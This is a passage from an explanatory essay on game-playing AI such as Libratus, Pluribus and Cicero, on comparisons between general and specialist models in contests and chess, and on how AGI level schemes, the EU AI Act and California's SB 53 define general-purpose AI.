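| 2 | Strong hand | 100% | −1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | Strong hand | 100% | −1 | −3 | −3 | +2 | +2 |

After the first hand, the program records a regret for not having called more, so it always calls. After two losses, the regrets are equal and it goes back to calling half the time, which happens to be the equilibrium for such a bet. If the program called less often, the opponent would profit from bluffing with every worthless hand. If it called more often, bluffing would lose money and the opponent would stop.

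In a full game, the program keeps a regret for every action at every decision point and plays against a copy of itself that learns in the same way. The probabilities can keep swinging from one hand to the next, but in two-player games of this kind, their average over all the hands approaches an equilibrium.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has about $10^{161}$ decision points, too many for CFR to visit them all. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus, the program they built at Carnegie Mellon University, overcame this problem.

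Before the match, Libratus solved a smaller version of the game that allowed only certain bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. For example, the 55 million possible hands in the third of the four betting rounds were sorted into 2.5 million groups. Running CFR on this version produced a *blueprint*, a strategy for the whole game that was detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones.

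During play, Libratus followed the blueprint at first. From the third betting round at the latest, it calculated a better strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards. It could not treat the rest of the hand as a separate game, because the right strategy also depends on what the players would have done in situations that did not arise. So it solved a modified game in which the opponent, for each pair of cards they might hold, could either play on or take a payment equal to the estimated value of those cards under the blueprint. Doing well in this game requires a strategy that makes playing on no more attractive than the payment, so the new strategy should be about as safe as the blueprint or better. If the opponent bet an amount that Libratus had not considered, it solved the rest of the hand again with that bet included. A separate component extended the blueprint, using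 the opponents' actual bets to decide which gaps to fill.

In 2017 Libratus beat four top specialists in two-player poker over 20 days and 120,000 hands, with a prize pool of $200,000. The large number of hands matters because luck strongly influences any short run of poker.

Pluribus, from 2019, plays six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. There can be many equilibria, and if each player picks a different one, the result may not be an equilibrium. Carnegie Mellon University acknowledged that Pluribus has no theoretical guarantees. Brown and Sandholm aimed to build a program that beat strong players in practice.

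Pluribus also computes a blueprint by self-play and then searches during the hand, but it looks only a few moves ahead. To avoid the mistake in the rock-paper-scissors example, it lets each player choose among four strategies for play beyond the point where the search stops: the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that works against only one of these strategies then scores poorly in the search.

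In the main match, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand, or $4.80 with a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) of $100. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear beforehand whether such techniques would be enough for the highest professional level.

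Pluribus's blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. *Let's Read*, a guide to the Pluribus paper, reports that Pluribus ran on two processors during play, compared with 100 for Libratus. OpenAI Five used thousands of graphics processors for months. Training cost is therefore a poor measure of how impressive a game-playing system is or how general its method is.

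Brown and Sandholm write that the techniques in Libratus use no expert knowledge or human data and are not specific to poker. This is broadly true of the algorithms, but Brown and Sandholm chose most of Libratus's bet sizes by looking at what earlier top poker programs did, and the leaning strategies in Pluribus are defined in terms of poker actions. Someone applying the programs to another game would have to replace both.

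CFR has been reused many times, mostly in poker. Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed* reports that Carnegie Mellon licensed the technology behind Libratus exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded to apply strategic reasoning in other fields. Sandholm therefore expected the methods to transfer, but the licence is not evidence that they did.

Better evidence comes from DeepMind's Student of Games, which combines a form of CFR with search and a neural network trained by self-play, as in AlphaZero. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position they see only occasionally. It beat strong existing programs at poker and Scotland Yard, but was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. Student of Games is a more general method than AlphaZero or Pluribus because it handles both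 open and hidden information, but its players are no broader than theirs because the researchers still trained a separate one for each game.

### Cicero

Seven players compete for control of Europe in Diplomacy. Before each move they negotiate in private, two at a time, and then everyone reveals their moves at once. Players need allies, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. Cicero, which the technology company Meta announced in November 2022, negotiates with people in ordinary English. In simplified form, it goes through these steps on each turn:

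1. A network trained on human games predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning algorithm looks for a good move for Cicero and adjusts the predictions, assuming that the other players also want to do well.
3. The plan becomes a pair of *intents*, which are the move that Cicero means to make and the move that it expects from the player it is writing to.
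4. A language model writes possible messages that fit those intents.
5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

Cicero repeats the process as replies arrive, so a conversation can change its plan.

The developers had about 125,000 human games from an online Diplomacy site. About 40,000 of these included conversations, totaling 12.9 million messages. The language model had already been trained on general text, but teaching it to write from intents required examples of messages paired with intents. To create these examples, the developers assumed that players usually talked about the moves they went on to make. They treated a later accusation of lying as a sign that the accused player's earlier messages did not match the move.

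The planning algorithm is related to the regret minimisation used in poker, and Noam Brown worked on both. But a program that learned Diplomacy purely by self-play might settle on habits that no human ally would understand. Cicero's planning therefore stays close to human play. It gives each move $a$ a probability according to

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a network imitating human players gives to the move, $u(a)$ is the score that Cicero expects from it, and $\lambda$ controls how closely Cicero follows people. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B has an expected score of 0.4 and A only 0.3. With $\lambda=0.1$, Cicero would choose B about 40% of the time. With $\lambda=0.05$, it would choose B about 65% of the time.

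Cicero played 40 games against 82 people on webDiplomacy.net, in a league with five-minute turns. The players were anonymous, and only one suspected that Cicero was a program. It sent an average of 130 messages per game. According to Meta AI, its average score was more than double that of its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero was not superhuman in the way that the best Go programs are, as The Conversation pointed out, although its article loosely interpreted the ranking to mean that about 10% of Cicero's opponents beat it.

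These results do not separate skill at negotiation from skill at choosing moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the two by analysing messages and running about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them. Its success therefore seems to come more from planning than from conversation.

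### How much of Cicero was hand-built?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published an analysis of Cicero within days of its announcement. They admired the system but argued that its success did not support the view that AI needs only larger networks and more data. Experts had decided in advance how to divide the problem into modules and connect them. They had also labelled thousands of messages by quality and built data sets to fix particular faults, such as miscounting the pieces on the board.

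Marcus and Davis also thought that little of Cicero would carry over to other tasks. They suspected that even a variant of Diplomacy would require retraining it almost from scratch. Cicero has no simple way to accept a new map or a changed rule, and retraining it the same way would require people to play about 125,000 more games. They pointed out that adapting AlphaZero to a 20-by-20 Go board, by contrast, would only require running self-play again, with very little new human work.

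There is also a reasonable case that Cicero is more general than its single game suggests. Nearly all of its skill is in trained networks, including those that predict moves, write messages and filter them. Nobody wrote rules for proposing an alliance or recognising that an ally is about to attack. Cicero needed data from human games partly because any system that has to cooperate with people must learn how they behave. Its two main ideas, controlling a language model with an explicit plan and keeping a planner close to human behaviour, do not depend on Diplomacy. Some of the same researchers had already used the idea of keeping a planner close to human behaviour in chess and Go.

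Hand-made structure can be temporary. AlphaGo's developers gave it Go-specific features that its successors did not use, and Berner and colleagues say that most of the scripts in OpenAI Five were there for "historical reasons". Supporters of learned systems could predict that Cicero's modules will also become unnecessary. The best test of that prediction would be a general model that played Diplomacy equally well without them.

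Marcus and Davis have the stronger case about Cicero itself, because its developers built it for one version of one game and tested it only there. The opposite view is more convincing about the methods. Meta released the code and let researchers request the trained models, so others could reuse the parts. Wongkamjan and colleagues reused Cicero, but for more games of Diplomacy.

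## One trained model for many tasks, compared with specialists

In July 2025 an OpenAI language model that the company had not made specifically for the International Mathematical Olympiad solved five of the six problems from that year's contest. Noam Brown, who had moved to OpenAI after working on Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero, contrasted the model with earlier AI results in Go, Dota, poker and Diplomacy. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Brown wrote that researchers had typically spent years on those earlier results, building an AI that mastered one domain and did little else.

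General models have often outperformed specialists on tasks that both have attempted, but differences in training and computing make it hard to tell how much of that advantage is due to their generality.

### How a model takes its task from the prompt

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the following sum as large as possible for text that people actually wrote:

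$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1};\theta)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the tokens of a passage, and each term of the sum measures how well the model predicted one token from those before it. The term is about −0.1 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about −4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

The formula does not mention any task, but a large collection of text contains translated sentences, answered exam questions and corrected essays. A model can't predict these well without some ability to translate, answer questions and correct writing. A user can then get a translation by writing a prompt that a translation would naturally follow.

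In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3, could do many different tasks. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to each task by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on thousands of examples of that task. The GPT-3 researchers instead kept the weights fixed and put the instruction and any examples in the prompt. In the *zero-shot* setting the prompt held only an instruction, in the *one-shot* setting it also held one worked example, and in the *few-shot* setting it usually held between 10 and 100 examples.

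On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was higher than those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 only occasionally did as well against fine-tuned models on other tests, and it struggled with some kinds of reading comprehension. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model that does better with examples in its prompt is learning a new task or recognising one from its training.

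### Gato and the cost of sharing one network

DeepMind's Gato applied the same idea to actions. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted text, pieces of images, button presses and robot arm movements into a single sequence of tokens, and trained one network of 1.2 billion weights to predict the text and the actions. For control tasks such as games, they prompted Gato with the start of a successful demonstration to show it what to do.

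Reed and colleagues trained a single model, Gato, on 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it reached at least half of an expert's score, on a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%. The expert was usually a specialist program trained on that task by reinforcement learning, and Gato learned by imitating recordings of it, so somebody had to build the specialists first. Half an expert's score is also a fairly low threshold, and the specialists still beat Gato at Atari.

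The researchers then trained a network of the same size and design on Atari alone. It did better than the average human on 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so on 23. This is an unusually clean comparison because so much else stayed the same. At this size, training one network on games, robots and photo captions made it considerably worse at the games. Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato might do better, but kept it small enough to control a real robot without delays. They also noted that general models that make better use of computing have tended to overtake specialised ones eventually.

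### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for *subtasks*, which are easier versions of a problem. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

OpenAI took part in the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a specialised version of its reasoning model o1. As OpenAI explains in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it first trained o1 further on programming problems. It then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

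1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The system ranked the groups by their test results and a learned measure of quality, using weights that OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

o1-ioi had the same ten hours as the students and scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the hand-designed procedure could not pick them out.

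OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model trained with more reinforcement learning and given no strategy designed for the IOI. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the system submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. This scored 395.64. During training, o3 learned to write a second, slow but simple program and check its fast program against it. This check replaced part of what OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

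The comparison is not entirely fair to the specialist, because o3 had more training and OpenAI tested it after the contest, though the company checked that the problems were not in o3's training data. Ratings on the contest site Codeforces help to separate the causes. The general model o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised this to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without either. This gain over o1 was about twice the gain from all the specialisation.

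OpenAI says it stopped making special models for programming contests. At the 2025 IOI, it used a group of general models and came sixth against 330 human contestants. The news site The Decoder reports that the best model in the group was the one that had solved the IMO problems. At that year's world finals for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system chose its own submissions "with no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever".

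In July 2026, an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which OpenAI sponsored. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness. In the algorithm division, it scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. It solved two problems that none of the 12 finalists could, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

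Other developers' IOI results suggest that specialisation is still useful. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how a general model, gpt-oss-120b, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems when combined with a pipeline for grouping and ranking its programs. A year later, several of the same researchers at the chip company NVIDIA specialised the model as well. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems while the contest was under way, compared with 498.27 for the best human. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. The system had the same time and submission limits as the students, but it also had up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors.

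Most of that advantage probably came from the pipeline, which wrote up to 1,800 programs for each problem and used the scores of earlier submissions to improve later ones. When Ficek and colleagues allowed only one answer to each of the 2025 problems, their specialised model got 59.4% of the points, while the general model GLM-5.2 got 66.0%. They had trained the specialised model on solutions written by GLM-5.2, the reverse of the approach used four years earlier for Gato, a general model that learned from specialists.

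Specialisation helped most in the researchers' smaller model, which uses about 3 billion weights for each token. Specialised training raised its score for a single answer from 21.7% to 48.5%, slightly above the 45.5% of a general model that uses 55 billion weights per token. This fits the Atari result. With a fixed amount of computing, the specialist tends to do better, and a general model overtakes it by being larger or better trained.

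### The mathematical olympiad

Google DeepMind used two specialist systems on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof combined a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm and searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that draws conclusions from the rules of geometry.

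A year later, the company used a version of its general model Gemini (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* gives the conditions for OpenAI's model in the same year and quotes an OpenAI researcher.

| System | Form of the problems | Time | Preparation for mathematics | Result |
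|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Formal language, after translation by hand | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for the others | Training on millions of formal problems; a geometry engine | 28 of 42 points |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | Official text | Within the students' time limit | Extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions, general hints about IMO problems | 35 of 42 points |
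| OpenAI's model (2025) | Official text | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Not specific to the IMO, according to OpenAI | 5 of 6 problems |

The problems change every year, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The drop in human help is clearer. In 2024 experts had to translate each problem before the systems could start, but in 2025 the models worked from the same problem statements as the students and wrote proofs in ordinary language.

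Gemini Deep Think was still not an unmodified general model, since Google gave it extra training on mathematical reasoning and some tips for the contest. The IMO's coordinators graded its answers, but the IMO did not check how Google had produced them. OpenAI's claim to generality depends even more on trust. Former IMO medallists graded its model's proofs, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* notes criticism of the company for disclosing little about the model's design and training.

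The research organisation Epoch AI argued that the 2025 olympiad results were not very surprising, because earlier models already had much of the necessary ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before the contest, solved one of the problems when testers counted the best of four attempts. So a general model could do some olympiad mathematics without special preparation, but it was far from a gold medal. The gap reflects both longer computation and olympiad training, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

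By 2026 the mathematics olympiad score was no longer informative. The Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote both reported full marks (Infostart, *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát*, 2026). Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. RedNote said that no person intervened during the test and that the organisers graded the solutions.

Even with its special preparation, Deep Think is more general than AlphaProof. A user can simply ask Deep Think a chemistry question, though the answer might be wrong. Using AlphaProof for chemistry would require expressing the questions in a formal language and supplying a way to check the answers.

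### Where specialists still lead

Chess is the best-documented case in which general models are still behind specialists. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 language models, gave o3 at its low reasoning setting a rating of 758 against chess engines, which is a beginner's level. o3's model family had already reached a gold-medal score at programming. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on Lichess, though the two rating scales differ. The specialised QUEEN was still over 600 points ahead of it, and Stockfish is much stronger than any human.

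Chess engines play better than language models partly because an engine can examine millions of positions a second, while a language model has to work through moves in text. Specialists can also be cheap. An ordinary laptop can run a superhuman chess engine, and the poker program Pluribus cost little to train. Even if a general model learned to play either game as well, using it to choose moves would be expensive.

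Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting also suit specialists. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms in a protein, and its GraphCast predicts wind, temperature and pressure around the globe. Developers could turn such data into tokens for a general model, as Reed and colleagues did with a robot arm's movements, but the model would have to use some of its training and capacity for tasks that most of its users will never need. It is often easier to let the general model run the specialist program and explain the result.

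### Tools and borrowed skill

A language model that only copies out moves from the chess engine Stockfish contributes almost nothing to the chess. If the model recognises for itself that an engine would help, calls it correctly and understands the reply, it contributes a very general skill at using tools, which it could also apply to a weather program. The chess skill still comes from Stockfish, so only the deployed system, which includes the model and the engine, has both skills.

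Removing the tool is a simple way to check whether a model or its tool has the skill. An early version of QUEEN, for instance, played far worse without its chess network. Another way is to change the task. If pawns could move backwards, Stockfish would be useless until someone rewrote it, while a model with its own chess skill might adapt.

A model deserves credit for a tool it makes itself, such as the slow program o3 wrote to check a fast one. If a model wrote a strong chess engine from scratch, that would show that it was good at programming and knew how chess engines work, but not that it could play well without the engine.

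This matters for predicting how the system will do on a task that has no specialist tool, though a user who only wants a good chess move has no reason to care.

### Is the breadth a sum of narrow trainings?

Most of these victories for general models came in mathematics and programming, where computers can often check answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, thinks this reveals a limit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate work in a domain when the underlying language model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Developers can then let a model attempt many problems and train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

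On this view, models remain "bound to task-specific training", but they now train on chains of reasoning instead of finished answers. Developers must pay for data and a checker in each new domain. A model that is good at algebra, programming and tax law might therefore be three specialists in one set of weights, and much of its apparent generality would come from developers adding domains. Gato shows that it is possible to build a broad model this way, since it learned most of its control tasks from separate specialists.

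The foundation also thinks that developers have trained their models on puzzles like its own earlier ones, whether they meant to or not. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until a supposedly new puzzle is close to one it has trained on. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC-AGI's numbering for colours, with green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the prompt gave neither the numbering nor the name of the benchmark.

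The foundation contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says does not depend on domain knowledge. That seems too strong, since a good lawyer can reason badly about statistics and would need practice to become good at it. The important question is how much practice in one domain helps in another.

The chess results support the objection. Chess meets both conditions, since there is plenty of writing about it and an engine can judge any move. The models that *LLM CHESS* tested in 2025 were strong at other kinds of reasoning but not at chess. If reasoning were one general skill that transferred easily between tasks, o3 should have earned a rating above 758.

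Olympiad proofs are evidence on the other side. A computer can check a proof in Lean exactly, but not one in ordinary English, so people had to grade the models' proofs in 2025. Perhaps the developers trained mainly on problems with checkable answers and the ability carried over to written proofs, which would itself be transfer, although between similar tasks. Or perhaps they found a good enough way to grade proofs automatically, in which case the need for exact checking is less of a limit than the foundation thinks.

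Games released after a model's training data ended are a more direct test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised that challenge. But this is a single demonstration, and the model may have needed to learn little, because the game is a sequel. GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten the original Slay the Spire, which players have written a great deal about. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test because their designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games, though scores on them depend heavily on the harness.

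The best-controlled evidence comes from an older study, of Gato. Reed and colleagues knew exactly what Gato had trained on, so they could leave out four tasks, then fine-tune a smaller version of the model on a few demonstrations of each. For balancing a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task, earlier training on all the other data gave the best results. For collecting apples in a 3D maze, training on similar mazes was enough, and the other data added no noticeable benefit. For the Atari game Boxing, earlier training did not help, and a network that started from random weights seemed to do better.

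Gato was also tested on a new task with a real robot, stacking blue blocks on green ones. Its earlier training data showed the robot stacking only red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of the new task, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Training Gato on many tasks together therefore worked better than training on each task separately, but the benefit shrank as the tasks became less alike. Current language models are far larger and have trained on far more data, so the benefit may now extend to less similar tasks. They can also combine skills, and users routinely ask them to, for example by requesting a summary of a contract in simple French. Nobody could train every combination separately, since 1,000 skills form 499,500 possible pairs.

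Repeating the Gato experiment on a current model would show how far its skills transfer. Researchers would train two copies of the model, leaving a whole domain out of one copy's training, and then compare how quickly each learned that domain. Only the model's developers can easily do this, because developers rarely disclose their training data. For everyone else, a model's success in mathematics and programming is good evidence of how it will perform on similar problems with clear answers, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on work that nobody has found a way to check.

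## Drawing the line: graded levels and legal definitions

Researchers can leave open how general a model is, but a regulator has to decide whether a law covers it, and anyone who tracks progress by sorting systems into categories has to decide where each one belongs. The main classification schemes all classify a chess program as narrow. They differ on a model that only writes code, and on a general model that a company has adapted for one job.

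### The Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme is a grid from Google DeepMind that sorts systems by generality and performance (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*). A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

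| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
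| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a chess program is compared with chess players. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged language models Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Emerging overall. Language models have since become far better at mathematics, so that rating is out of date.

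The grid classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they were built. AlphaZero and Stockfish share a cell, although AlphaZero's learning procedure also produced strong players of shogi and Go. A general method doesn't affect a system's place in the grid unless it produces a general model.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a test for the levels. They left open which tasks count, which are compulsory and how many a system has to pass, though they expected the share to be very high without reaching 100%. The required share can greatly affect a model's level. For example, a model might perform at the 95th percentile on 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and at the 20th percentile on the other 40. It would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, but only Emerging if it means 90%.

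These gaps remain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that the scheme has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, argues that existing tests still do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of cognitive abilities that future tests should cover.

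### More than two categories

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "Broad", for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, go further. They object that generality is a matter of degree, and that forecasting an AI agent's effects requires knowing how narrow or general it is. Below is their scale, which also has a zero level for systems that can't do any task:

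- G.1: The agent masters one specific task but can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is their example.
- G.2: It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games. They put Waymo's self-driving car here because driving involves a bundle of tasks.
- G.3: It works successfully in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level.
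- G.4: It works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: It can do every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately, and Waymo's car scores higher on it than ChatGPT-3.5.

The objection is a fair criticism of the grid's two columns, but less so of the idea behind them, since Morris and colleagues also define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some standard. The five levels have their own problems. G.3 is very wide, covering everything from a 2022 chatbot to a model that falls just short of a majority of domains. Whether a model has reached a majority depends on how someone divides human thinking into domains and how well the model must do in each. Having more levels makes a mistake less serious, since a system placed one level too high is still roughly in the right place. But a law usually needs a single cut-off above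 which a company has duties.

### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act gives companies that provide *general-purpose AI models* special duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose, however it is released, if it displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition mentions but does not require training on large amounts of data by *self-supervision*, in which the right answers come from the data themselves (as when a model predicts the next word of a text). It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

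The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule that is easier to check. A model should normally count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than $10^{23}$ *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the basic calculations of a computer.
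- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. Text includes computer code.

The Commission chose $10^{23}$ because it is typical for a model with a billion weights and a large amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models shows how the number comes about:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training computation in FLOP, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with a billion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion weights after about 1.7 trillion. The draft had suggested $10^{22}$, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the models below $10^{23}$ in its examples were not typical of those the Act should cover. Academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research.

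The Commission included the condition on outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other type of output allows such a wide range of tasks. It admits that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for generality, and says it may consider benchmarks in future.

A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails them can still qualify if it is competent at a wide range. The Commission gives examples of models trained on $10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold. One that only transcribes speech meets both conditions, because it produces text, but is too narrow to be general-purpose. The same is true of models that only read text aloud or write songs. A model for chess, video games or weather fails the condition on outputs and is also too narrow.

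The Act presumes that general-purpose models above a second threshold, $10^{25}$ FLOP, are among the most capable, and therefore gives their providers further duties to assess and reduce risks.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now impose fines.

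The EU had amended the Act a few days earlier with its Digital Omnibus on AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, but none that alters the definition of a general-purpose model. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists guidelines up to July 2026, and the latest it lists on general-purpose models are from 2025.

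### California's definition

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the largest *foundation models*. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than $10^{26}$ operations.

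SB 53 therefore uses its computation threshold only to pick out the largest of the models that are already general by its other three conditions, whereas the Commission uses its first threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, as evidence that a model is general. A chess program would not become a frontier model under SB 53 however much computation its developer used. The weakness of the California wording is the word "designed", which leaves room for argument about what a developer intended.

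### Why general models are harder to evaluate

Some legislation does not separate the two kinds of AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give the example of a New Mexico bill, HB 60. The bill covers AI that generates content, yet it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A company could disclose those factors for a credit-scoring model with a few dozen known inputs, but nobody could do so in a useful way for a chatbot's answer.

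Wang, Selbst and colleagues distinguish task-specific from general-purpose systems by how developers train them. Developers of a task-specific system start with a task and examples of correct answers. Developers of a general-purpose system use self-supervision and have no particular task in mind beyond the prediction that training requires. The paper's main argument about oversight is about how this affects evaluation.

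Developers of a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay loans can test it by holding back some past loans from training and counting its errors on them. They know what to measure because it is what they trained the model to do, and they know which inputs to cover because the model will only receive loan applications. An outside auditor with the same data and measure should get the same result. Laws that demand audits and impact assessments rely on these properties.

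A general model lacks all of them. It is trained to predict text, but people want to use it for other things, so evaluators test abilities such as reasoning or language understanding, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that these scores are only loosely related to performance on real work. The results also change with the prompt and any fine-tuning, and nobody can list all the model's uses in advance.

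From this they conclude that regulators should usually target what people do with AI and the effects it has, whatever the technology. They criticise SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, because it would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or help to cause critical harm. In their view, harm depends heavily on who uses a model and how. They also think a limit on computation could include a harmless climate model and miss a cheap misinformation bot. The Commission's condition on outputs excludes the climate model, but a small, efficient language model trained with less than $10^{23}$ FLOP can still be missed.

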